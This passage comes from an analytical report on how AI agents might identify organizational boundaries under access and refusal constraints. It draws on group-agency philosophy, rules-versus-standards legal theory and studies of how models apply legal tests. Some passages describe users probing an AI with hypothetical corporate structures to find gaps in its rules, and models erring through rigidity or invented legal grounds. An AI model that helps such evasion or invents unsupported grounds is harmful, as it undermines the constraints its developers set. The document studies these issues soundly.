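The philosopher John Danley objected that only beings with minds can intend anything, and that the chart often doesn't match how companies actually decide. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) defends French and counts both formal and informal decisions as products of the structure. That answers the objection about the chart, but it makes the test harder to use, because outsiders can't look up a company's informal habits as they can its chart.

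Other defenses of collective agency would draw the boundary elsewhere. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) mentions arguments from solidarity and shared intentions, and from the benefits of membership. Either could include a football club's supporters, who feel strongly that they belong together but cannot, as a group, sign a contract or admit an agent to a server.

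### List and Pettit's conditions

The most influential account is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their three conditions for an agent of any kind:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
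- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Elm meets all three. It has a sales forecast and a profit target, and when the forecast for garden benches falls, its staff make fewer benches.

A skeptic could reply that "Elm expects a poor summer" is shorthand for what Elm's managers expect. List answers that economists explain what firms do, and political scientists what states do, by treating them as agents with goals. If every good explanation needs that assumption, we have a provisional reason to believe it. For List, the success of such an explanation is only evidence that the group meets the three conditions. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold that being an agent simply means being predictable in this way.

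Briggs's *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) points out that List and Pettit make two claims that seem to conflict. They hold that groups have attitudes that can't be analyzed into those of their members, and also that good explanations shouldn't invoke any force above individuals and their actions. A vote on a small board shows how both claims can be true.

### Three directors and two premises

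Suppose Birch asks Elm to let its AI agent in. Elm's three directors agree that Elm should admit the agent if, and only if, the job would help Elm and the agent is safe. They vote as follows:

| Director | Would the job help Elm? | Is the agent safe? | Should Elm admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bose | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

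In the discursive dilemma, each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of two premises while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If three directors decided on both premises by tossing coins, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. The figure would approach 25% on a very large board.

The board can vote only on whether to admit the agent, and refuse. But then it can't give Birch a reason, because most directors think the job would help and most think the agent is safe. Or it can vote on those two premises and accept what follows, so Elm admits an agent that two of its three directors would turn away. If the board adds a third condition, that the job is legal, voting on the premises could even admit an agent that all three directors would turn away. This happens when each director doubts a different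 condition, because every condition then passes by two votes to one.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

1. Work for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
2. Give every member's opinion the same weight.
3. Settle each question only from the members' opinions on that question, in the same way for every question.
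4. Always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A board that must stay consistent usually gives up the third requirement. It lets its answers to some questions settle its answers to others, so it may have to overrule most of its members on some questions. List and Pettit take this as a sign of agency at the level of the group. To predict whether Elm will admit the agent, you need to know Elm's procedure and its decisions on related questions, as well as what each director thinks about admitting it. As List stresses, the group's views still depend entirely on its members' views taken together, though the two may not match on a particular question.

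A departure from the majority is weak evidence of group agency, though. A club that needs two-thirds of the votes to change its rules can also depart from its majority, and so can a committee that draws lots. A board's response when it notices a conflict between its decisions is better evidence. Boards often settle connected questions months apart. If Elm's directors accept one premise in January and the other in February, but most want to refuse in March, a board that cares about consistency must overrule the March majority or reopen an earlier decision.

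### Rovane and the commitment to unity

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means bringing together all beliefs and desires, resolving the conflicts among them and acting on the result. Nobody fully succeeds, so an agent needs only the commitment. On this view, the edge of a human body has no special importance. Several people can form one agent when a joint project requires them to deliberate as one, and a single human being could contain more than one agent.

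Rovane's view suggests that we can find where an organization ends by checking who has to fix contradictions. Suppose Alder expects sales to fall and plans to order fewer parts, while Dogwood, which makes those parts, is hiring for a boom. If they are one agent, somebody has to treat the mismatch as a mistake and correct it, whereas two separate agents can just disagree, and one of them will lose money. An investigator could look through both companies' budgets for such conflicts and find out who settled them, and in whose interest.

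### Five cases

The conditions give clear answers at the extremes and much less clear ones for business groups:

| Case | Group agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a working board | Yes | It has forecasts and targets, and its staff act on them |
| A market | No | Prices carry information, but the market has no goal and nobody acts for it |
| A crowd | No | Each person acts on his or her own beliefs and goals |
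| A holding company with autonomous subsidiaries | Several, plus one for some matters | The parent decides about capital, and each subsidiary decides the rest |
| Two firms run by one committee | One or two | It depends on whether the committee has one plan or two |

List excludes the pedestrians on a street because calling them an agent doesn't help explain their behavior. He also excludes workers on strike, even if they share an intention and all gain from the result, because people can act jointly without creating a new agent. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people come to coordinate their intentions. In a strike, coordination is enough to bring the workers out together, but a strike committee that bargains, makes commitments and keeps them has a much better claim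 to be an agent.

The two firms with one committee may be one agent or two, depending on how the committee decides. If it makes one forecast and moves money to wherever it earns most, the firms are one agent, though they are registered separately. If it keeps a separate plan for each firm and refuses to sacrifice one to the other, as a professional trustee does with two clients, they are two agents that share all their decision-makers. So an investigator can't tell which they are just from finding the same names on both boards.

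Many real committees plan some matters jointly and leave others to each firm. Two firms may buy supplies under one plan but hire separately, and List and Pettit's conditions don't specify how much joint planning makes them one agent. It would probably help an AI to ask whether the firms act as one agent for a particular kind of decision. If Birch's agent is considering entering a server, the relevant question is whether the companies decide as one about access to their systems, regardless of how they make other decisions.

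Under this test, Elm is a separate agent because it runs itself. Alder has the power to replace Elm's directors but isn't using it. The whole Alder group, including Elm, may still be one agent when it decides how to divide its capital, much as a state can contain cities that govern themselves.

Dogwood is harder to classify. Network measures of integration group it with Alder, but companies can share systems and exchange messages often without sharing a plan. Alder chose Dogwood's chief executive, but that doesn't establish whose goals she pursues. The two companies decide as one if she regularly gives up Dogwood's profit for Alder's benefit and they reconcile their budgets, but not if she bargains hard with Alder over the price of parts.

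### Causal tests for agents

Computer scientists have tried to identify agents by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock blocking a pipe will stay as it is if the pipe gets wider.

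Their simplest example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters cut the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of it, going right wins only 30% of the time and the mouse switches to the left. That switch is the evidence of agency. Applied to Dogwood, the procedure would run like this:

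1. Choose the variables, such as the price Dogwood charges Alder for parts, Dogwood's profit and Alder's profit.
2. Change how one variable depends on its causes, let the companies learn of the change, hold everything else fixed, and see which policies respond.
3. Label a variable a decision if its policy responds to such changes, but stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything.
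4. Label a variable a goal if a decision still responds to changes in it after the experimenter cuts off its own further effects.
5. Assign decisions and goals to one agent if these responses connect them.

If Dogwood lowers its price whenever doing so helps Alder, even at a cost to itself, Alder's profit is one of Dogwood's goals. Alder pursues the same profit, so the procedure would place both companies in one agent.

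The last step also causes a serious error. Kenton and colleagues found that the procedure merges a human and a robot that share a goal, although they are two agents. By the same logic, it would merge two charities that have never been in contact but both aim to reduce malaria deaths. As with Markov blankets, the results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the diagram left out Alder's profit, the procedure would wrongly identify a cause of that profit, such as the quantity of parts Alder receives, as the goal.

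Kenton and colleagues' treatment of thermostats suggests how to classify shell companies. A thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it would keep working the same way if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. A shell company that forwards payments under standing orders resembles the thermostat, because it keeps forwarding them until someone changes the orders. The agent is therefore the shell company together with whoever gives the orders.

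*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure, based on how well assuming a goal predicts what a system does.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) set out to define a collective agent, which neither of the works above tried to do. They want to know when several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. Their main example is a machine learning system in which one program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the reward. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither is trying to get the reward, but the pair behaves as if it were. A company could work the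 same way if its salespeople pursued whatever its analysts rated highly and the analysts' pay depended on predicting profit correctly.

Kenton and colleagues had drawn the actor and critic as a single agent without showing why that was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply a reason, which is that a group counts as one agent if a simple model, in which it acts rationally toward one goal, is a valid abstraction of the detailed model. This means that the simple model preserves the detailed model's causal relationships. They also use the framework to measure how far different voting mechanisms turn a set of voters into a collective agent. A board might therefore become more or less of an agent by changing how it votes.

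Anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues separate out trivial agents, whose behavior never varies with the circumstances. A group can also qualify as an agent under one definition of rational behavior and fail under another. Because they look only at behavior, they may count more groups as agents than List does. They mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that people might intuitively call an agent even though its members want different things. That seems too broad for deciding where an organization ends, since nobody can ask a market for permission.

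### Is agency a reason for respect?

An AI doesn't necessarily owe Elm anything, even if Elm passes every test for agency. List distinguishes rights that rest on a being's own moral importance from derivative rights, which are justified by the good they do for others. He thinks that only a being with at least the potential for conscious experience can have rights of the first kind, and that organizations lack that potential. A university has derivative rights to own buildings and sign contracts because people benefit when it can. On this view, Elm's agency makes it capable of using rights, but the reason to grant them is the benefit to human beings and perhaps other animals.

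Agency is more closely connected with blame. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) holds that an organization is fit to be held responsible if it can judge right and wrong and act on its judgments, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. He argues that this responsibility does not reduce to that of the members. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual seemed to bear enough of the blame to match the harm.

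This matters for restrictive constraints. If a developer refuses to serve Alder as a penalty for something Alder did, the penalty should fall on the agent that decided to do it. Elm had no part in the decision and can fairly complain if it suffers too.

For protective constraints, Lovett and Riedener's *Group agents and moral status* offers the more useful argument. The paper starts from a puzzle. Breaking a promise to the University of Oxford seems wrong, and a man who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude. Yet Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and a government may break up Standard Oil without doing anything comparable to killing a person.

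One solution is that only the members matter, so the man's debt is to the people who ran the orphanage. Lovett and Riedener give three reasons why this doesn't work. The debt seems to stay with the orphanage after those people leave. They may only have done their jobs, which by itself earns no special gratitude. The man also can't settle the debt by buying each of them flowers while the orphanage closes for lack of money.

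Lovett and Riedener conclude that we owe organizations themselves nothing, which rules out the opposite solution, that the organization itself has moral claims. A theory that bases all claims on rational agency would give Goldman Sachs the right to vote, and one that bases them on well-being would give organizations no claims if they have no well-being. On their view, the claims belong to the organization's members, who have an interest in willingly taking part in a group that acts successfully. Lying to the group, stealing from it or breaking promises to it damages that interest. As they acknowledge, the argument relies on a disputed theory that claims come from interests. But it gives critics who care only about individuals a reason to care where the group ends, because an individual's interest in running a good shop with others depends on what happens to the shop.

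If they are right, Birch's agent would wrong Elm's staff by deleting records they need, even though Alder owns every share. A shell company would generate few such claims, since hardly anyone takes part in it. A company run entirely by AI agents could meet List's conditions for agency, but unless those agents can themselves fare well or badly, only its shareholders and other people with a stake in it would have claims.

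People who have no role in an organization's decisions can also have interests at stake. A hospital's patients, for example, may lose more than its staff do if an AI copies its records. An AI that protected organizations only for the sake of those who decide and work in them would give the patients' interests too little weight.

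## When is a precise rule better than a broad standard?

Someone who wants to know whether Alder and Dogwood make decisions as a single organization has to study how they settle their budgets and then make a judgment. Comparing their company numbers takes no judgment, because whoever chose the formal test made the decision in advance. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether to prefer standards, which require judgment in each case, or rules, which settle the matter beforehand. Much of their reasoning applies to instructions for an AI.

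### The cost of deciding in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as an economic one. A rule typically costs more to write, because the drafters have to work out what it requires before any case arises. A standard typically costs more to apply, because the people who act on it, and those who judge them, have to work that out themselves. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, r and s the costs of applying each of them once, and n the number of applications. The rule is cheaper in total when

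```
R + n r  <  S + n s,     which is the same as     n (s − r)  >  R − S
```

In other words, the rule pays if the savings from all its applications exceed the extra cost of writing it.

Suppose a developer has to refuse Alder's organization. A rule about shareholdings costs $500,000 to write, since lawyers must settle how to follow chains, what to do about exactly half and how to treat companies that own each other. A standard, "refuse any business integrated with Alder", costs $20,000. A lawyer spends $20 worth of time applying the rule to one customer and $400 worth applying the standard. An AI spends a tenth of a cent on the rule and five cents on the standard. With these invented figures, the totals are:

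| Who applies it | Applications | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 100 | $502,000 | **$60,000** |
| Lawyers | 100 million | **$2 billion** | $40 billion |
| AI | 100 | $500,000 | **$20,005** |
| AI | 100 million | **$600,000** | $5 million |

A precise rule becomes cheaper than a broad standard after about 1,260 applications if lawyers apply the constraint, and after about 9.8 million if an AI does. A standard therefore stays cheaper for far more applications with an AI, but an AI service may also apply the constraint far more often than any law office could.

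The comparison also depends on whether the standard is applied to each request or to each company. If the 100 million requests come from 50,000 companies, the AI can judge each company once, for $2,500 in all, and then look up the stored answer for a tenth of a cent per request. The standard then costs $122,500, about a fifth as much as the rule. Courts make a similar saving when they follow precedent. But stored answers go out of date when companies change, and an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar servers has no stored answers to use. The same arithmetic is a reason not to draft clauses for rare cases. If circular shareholdings turn up twice a year, a clause about them will probably never save as much as it cost to draft.

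Kaplow's other argument for rules is that people are more likely to act as a norm requires if they can easily find out beforehand how it applies to them. Dogwood's managers can count Alder's shares before they build a product on the AI, but they would have to guess how the AI will interpret "integrated".

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. "At least 50 percent, or at least 25 percent and the power to pick the chief executive" is still a rule, and it covers Dogwood, which a plain 50 percent rule misses. If a rule seems too crude, adding conditions to it may fix the problem without switching to a standard.

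### Rules that bind when they are wrong

In this simple form, the inequality leaves out the harm from mistakes. Suppose each mistake costs $10, the rule gives the wrong result for 1% of customers because it is over- or under-inclusive, and the AI misjudges 0.5% of them under the standard. The average cost per application, including mistakes, is then 10.1 cents for the rule and 10 cents for the standard, so the standard is cheaper however often the AI applies it. If the AI also misjudges 1% under the standard, the rule is again cheaper at 100 million applications. When lawyers did the work, five cents' worth of mistakes hardly mattered beside their fees. When an AI does it for pennies, error rates largely decide which is cheaper, so experiments on how accurately models apply legal tests are important.

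Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why rules produce such mistakes and why people might accept them. A minimum driving age of sixteen generalizes about who drives responsibly, and it is wrong about careful fifteen-year-olds and reckless adults. Schauer counts the generalization as a rule only if it is "entrenched", meaning that officials follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. An official who sets the age limit aside for a careful fifteen-year-old is treating it as a rule of thumb, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. He also describes a compromise, "rule-sensitive particularism", in which the official looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule among the reasons.

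So whether a sentence works as a rule depends on how its reader treats it. Suppose an AI has orders to refuse requests from any company in which Alder owns at least half, and Elm, one such company, asks for help designing a garden bench. If the AI treats the order as entrenched, it refuses. If it treats the order as a rule of thumb, it helps, because the design doesn't benefit Alder. Under the compromise, it would usually refuse but might make an exception in an emergency, such as a fire in Elm's workshop. Precise wording is therefore not enough to secure the benefits of a rule, and a developer who wants them also has to train the AI to follow the rule even when it seems mistaken.

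Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly can fail to cover a case its drafters never imagined. For example, a test of "50 percent or more of the shares" can't be applied to a foundation that Alder finances, because a foundation has no shares.

Schauer observes that narrowing a rule seems less presumptuous than extending it. If a restaurant's sign bars dogs, letting in a guide dog seems to assert less authority than keeping out bears and pigs. He adds that the difference depends on which mistakes one fears most. For an AI under a protective constraint, narrowing the rule is more presumptuous. An AI that extends "stay out of other companies' systems" to cover an unregistered tenants' group restricts only itself, whereas one that makes exceptions gives itself access. A developer could sensibly let an AI extend a protective rule but not narrow it. Neither is safe with a restrictive constraint,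 because an AI that extends the rule turns away an innocent customer and one that narrows it may serve a forbidden one.

### Who gains from each form

A precise rule lets Alder stop just short of the threshold, for example by holding a 49.9% stake. It can also make it easier for Alder to tell when nobody is checking. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) compares what people learn when a state leaves its laws unenforced. If the law is a rule, the lack of enforcement is a fairly clear sign that the state lacks the capacity to enforce it, and people can break it to some extent with impunity. If the law is a standard, the sign is less clear, and the uncertainty may keep people compliant.

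Suppose an AI serves a company in which Alder secretly owns 80%. If the AI applies a 50% ownership rule, Alder can infer from the service that the AI cannot detect those shares, whereas under a broad standard Alder can't tell whether the AI missed the connection or judged it harmless. But Alder can describe a thousand hypothetical corporate structures to the same AI and note which ones it accepts, which nobody can do with a committee of officials. A standard may therefore lose much of its useful uncertainty once a widely available model applies it. A drafter can add a clause against deliberate avoidance to the rule, but that clause is itself a standard.

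Schauer thinks people overstate predictability, and he cares more about how rules distribute power. A police officer who may ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides how fast a car was going, but not which speeds are unlawful or whom to excuse. An officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" decides all three. Similarly, an AI that applies a 50% rule decides how many shares Alder holds, while an AI that applies an "integrated business" standard also decides how much integration is too much. Anyone who distrusts the AI's judgment, or expects users to manipulate it, has a reason to prefer the rule even if the standard would produce fewer mistakes.

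The choice between rules and standards also reflects moral views. Duncan Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) argues that disputes about the form of law and its substance are aspects of a single conflict. Kennedy links rules with individualism, the view that people may pursue their own interests up to a known limit and should look after themselves. He links standards with altruism, the view that people owe some consideration to those they deal with. An individualist would say that Alder may reduce its stake to 49.9%, since it followed the rule and others could have read the same rule. An altruist would say that Alder exploited a gap and that the AI should consider what Alder was trying to do.

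The link is loose, however. A minimum wage is a precise rule with an altruistic purpose, and a tenants' group may be safer with a flat ban on access to its folder than with a standard that its landlord's lawyers can argue about. Still, Kennedy's account is a useful warning to developers who think the choice is purely technical. A developer who adopts the formal test for restrictive constraints also accepts, perhaps without noticing, that companies may use separate entities however they please.

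### When a machine does the judging

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalog of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible scenarios. Suppose the goal is that agents should enter a company's systems only with valid consent. A machine would predict how a well-informed judge would rule on Elm's server, given the contracts, the staff and past dealings between the companies. Birch's agent would receive only the command "do not open this server", which would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the facts as a standard.

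Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues instead that the same trend should favor standards. Their main disadvantage is that people can't be sure how they apply, and better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. From day to day the two systems would look alike, because the agent gets an instant answer in both, but they would differ when the prediction is wrong. An agent that opened the wrong server on instructions broke no law if the command is itself the law. But if the standard remains the law, the command was only advice, and Birch is answerable for relying on it.

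Both forecasts depend on a machine having past decisions to learn from. Courts have written a great deal about debts between companies in a group, but hardly anything about whether an agent working for one sister company may open another's server. CFIUS has decided hundreds of cases about control but keeps them confidential. A machine would have to extrapolate from decisions made for other purposes, and might do so with unjustified confidence.

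Kaplow's model also leaves out a difference between a court and an AI agent. When a standard governs people, a court may later decide whether someone's action was reasonable, and the court, unlike the actor, has no interest in the answer. Birch's agent applies the standard to its own conduct while it has a job to finish, and no one else checks that conduct against the standard unless someone reviews its logs.

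In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) examines what would happen if a machine applied the American negligence test, which is based on how a reasonably prudent person would have behaved. He expects supporters of automation to favor readings that are easy to compute, such as treating average behavior as reasonable. Similarly, a developer in a hurry might reduce "integrated business" to whether two companies share an email domain, which would turn a standard into a crude rule without changing its wording. Sheppard shows how much depends on the quality we are willing to accept by imagining every lawsuit settled by spinning a wheel of fortune, which would be very cheap to automate.

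Sheppard expects better technology to ease the problem of crude readings. But juries now apply the negligence test, and he argues that replacing them with a machine, however good, would end a long-valued form of democratic participation. No jury decides whether Dogwood belongs to Alder, so that loss is smaller here. Dogwood would still want a person who could hear its objections and had to give reasons, and a rule gives it something more definite to appeal to, because it can show that Alder owns 30% and the rule's threshold is 50%.

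Scale also makes mistakes worse because every copy of a model can make the same one. If a thousand human reviewers judge Dogwood independently, some will get it right, and Dogwood can try another supplier's reviewer. If every copy of one model makes the same error, Dogwood is refused everywhere that model runs. An error rate of 0.1% over 100 million applications means 100,000 wrong answers, many of them probably the same mistake repeated. One correction can fix them all, if somebody notices the mistake. People can often find it in advance by reading the text of a rule, but with a standard they have to watch what the AI does.

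### Principles and cases in AI alignment

Some legal scholars of AI nevertheless think rules are inadequate. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argued that nobody can specify in advance the "if-then" rules that would guarantee good behavior from an AI, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen between them. Standards let people apply shared expectations to situations that nobody described. The foundation with no shares is a small example of such a situation.

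Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, since both extend patterns from past material to new situations and need guidance when several extensions fit. He finds that developers still write most of the policies that supply this guidance, and that instructions to be "helpful" or "fair" leave the interpretation to the model. When a customer tells an AI to refuse "businesses integrated with Alder", much of the power that Schauer describes therefore goes to the developer rather than the AI, because the developer's training shapes what the model takes "integrated" to mean. A new version of the model could start or stop refusing Dogwood even though the customer changed nothing.

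Caputo's remedy is to define principles through decided cases. One existing approach is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that another model gives according to written principles. Another trains models on a collection of example cases with agreed outcomes. Each has a gap, because principles are vague and examples don't show which of their features matter. Caputo proposes combining them. For the Alder group, the procedure might run like this:

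1. Choose a principle, such as "treat businesses that act together as one organization".
2. Have a model generate cases that test it, such as Dogwood with Alder's stake at 10%, 30% and 45%, with and without shared computer systems.
3. Ask people to decide each case and explain why.
4. Train the AI on the decisions and the reasons.

Caputo borrows from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein the idea that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. Someone who cares about ownership and someone who cares about teamwork would both place a wholly owned subsidiary with Alder's own staff inside the organization, so the AI could treat that case as settled. But they would disagree about Elm, which Alder owns but does not run, and about Dogwood. The method would therefore produce agreement mainly on easy cases, where the AI needs little help.

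Caputo, drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, recommends handling such conflicts with "meta-principles" for how a model should weigh its principles against each other. One could be that an agent unsure whether two companies are one should treat them as separate when deciding on access to data. That is a fairly precise rule about how to use a standard, and it seems more useful to Birch's agent than another hundred examples.

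### Consequences for the three tests

The simplest formal test avoids Kaplow's trade-off because it is easy both to write and to apply. The state already pays for the company register, so the drafter only has to write a sentence about matching company numbers. Any argument against the test therefore has to be about its mistakes. These do little harm if an agent that wrongly treats two companies as separate just has to ask for permission, but a lot of harm if they let Alder buy forbidden goods through Elm.

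An ownership test looks like a typical rule, but it may be expensive to apply. If Alder's shares in a customer pass through four countries and a nominee (someone who holds shares for another person), tracing them might cost $1,000, while judging whether the two companies share staff might cost $400. Then s − r is negative, and a rule that also costs more to write can never recover that cost. The threshold "50 percent or more" is precise, but that doesn't make the shares easier to trace. Control tests vary more. Worked examples like those in the CFIUS regulation settle common situations in advance and leave unusual ones to judgment, an approach that roughly follows from Kaplow's reasoning.

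Functional tests, including those based on group agency, make most sense when decisions are few, mistakes have serious consequences and somebody has time to gather evidence. These conditions hold for a developer deciding whether to supply one very large customer, but not for an agent looking at a login screen.

This theory does not supply the purpose of a constraint. Kaplow and Schauer can identify a test's mistakes only by comparing its results with what the drafter wanted to achieve. If a developer never says whether it wants to keep money from Alder's shareholders or chips from Alder's managers, the AI has to guess, even under a rule, in cases the rule does not cover.

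## How reliably do AI models apply rules and standards?

A functional test is practical for an AI only if models apply standards accurately. The most direct comparison of a rule with a standard uses a hypothetical car accident.

### One accident under a rule and a standard

When people from one American state crash in another, the court first has to decide which state's law governs the claim. Some states still follow an old rule, *lex loci delicti*, and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others use a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

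Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case about which state's law governs an accident. Some judges decided it as a court in Wyoming, which still uses a rule that points to the state where the accident happened. Others decided it as a court in South Dakota, which uses a standard that normally points to the state where both parties live. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, so a correct answer depended on using the right test. The experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all. It produced only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions.

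Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner thinks this consistency may be a weakness, because law students also apply the law rigidly and few people would want them as judges.

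Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, as the original experiment had. They caution that a judge who departs from a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. In *Law matters less than we thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the old rule. The judges may have done this out of habit, or because they had concluded that the place of the accident mattered most. In the second case, the comparison understates the judges' reliability.

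Still, the result is encouraging for the functional test because it shows that a model can apply a standard without falling back on a rule. But the case file contained every fact that GPT-5 needed, and the standard had an accepted answer. GPT-5's task was like deciding whether Dogwood is integrated with Alder after being told that Alder signs all of Dogwood's purchase orders. The experiment also used only one accident, so it can't show how often GPT-5 would err across hundreds of different cases.

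### Following the law or doing justice

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had earlier tested GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy did influence the 31 federal judges in the original experiment. They tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked. This insensitivity to sympathy is mostly welcome in a boundary test, because Dogwood shouldn't escape a ban on Alder just because it makes wheelchairs.

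A functional test does require weighing, however, because some links between two companies often suggest a single organization while others suggest two. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, on short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just result. Such cases have no single correct answer, so the study did not score errors. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the legal rule against the just result. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

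Suppose a developer tells an AI to refuse companies that Alder majority-owns, but to be fair to those that had no part in Alder's conduct. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the AI might follow one half of this instruction and neglect the other, so Elm's treatment could depend on which half the AI took to be the main one. The inference is uncertain, because weighing shared staff against separate budgets under one standard is a different task, which a model could do well even if it is bad at balancing a rule against justice.

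Showing the models precedents or requiring them to give reasons changed little. Putting a few decided cases in the prompt to explain "integrated business" may therefore not help a developer much, though training a model on many cases, as Caputo proposes, might work better. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid. A developer could likewise ask the model how an experienced company lawyer would classify Dogwood.

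### Too rigid or unsupported

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, measured which way models err. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and text. Lawyers wrote up three judgments for each case: the court's actual decision, one that applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and one that relies on legal grounds the record doesn't support. For a hungry man who stole bread, these might be a suspended sentence, the usual prison term, and an acquittal under a law that doesn't exist.

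Each model chose a charge, an outcome and a sentence, and a formula found which of the three judgments was closest in outcome and sentence. The numbers below convert the published percentages for the 128 evaluation cases back into cases:

| Model | Closest to the court | Too rigid | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
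| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four are commercial models, and the last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail by rigidly returning the statute's default outcome, and open-weight models by arguing from unsupported grounds. But the open-weight models made at least as many rigid errors as any commercial model. It is more accurate to say that the commercial models rarely invent grounds, which leaves rigidity as their main fault. This is uncertain for Gemini, whose 12 errors split seven to five between the two types.

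A model that counted shares in Dogwood's case would be too rigid, because the instruction is about how the companies work together. A model might also give an unsupported answer, such as grouping Dogwood with Alder because their logos look alike.

Tu and colleagues also built a system that separates finding facts from judging. One agent investigates each element of the offense, such as whether an injury occurred, and another then applies the law to the findings, with guidance from earlier cases. With this system, Qwen's judgments came closest to the court's in 109 cases, compared with 70 without it. When they removed the part that organizes the facts by element, unsupported judgments rose from 7 to 17. An AI applying a functional test should probably also record the evidence on managers, staff, money and computer systems before it decides anything.

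### Small changes in wording

A model can also be accurate on one version of a question and fail on another. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about how ordinary people would read a legal text could wildly change a model's conclusions, and that the models' answers matched human judgments only weakly to moderately. Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel got better results with the "reasonable person" standard. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) says the chatbots came close to human judgment but were not perfect and showed some worrisome trends.

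A developer might try to avoid such instability by having a model turn the standard into a formal rule once and then running that rule as a program. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine leading models do this for ten provisions of EU law. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that meet given conditions, to find cases where two versions of a provision disagreed. How similar two versions looked did not predict how similarly they behaved. Some of the disagreements matched real controversies among legal commentators.

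For a majority-ownership test, the solver could find a company like Fir, on which the recursive and multiplicative methods disagree, before the AI had to classify a real customer like it. The developer could then openly choose which method the test uses.

### When the company argues back

If an AI refuses Dogwood because of its ties to Alder, Dogwood will contest the decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how far good advocacy sways a model. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had split the real judges, so competent lawyers could reasonably favor either side. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge.

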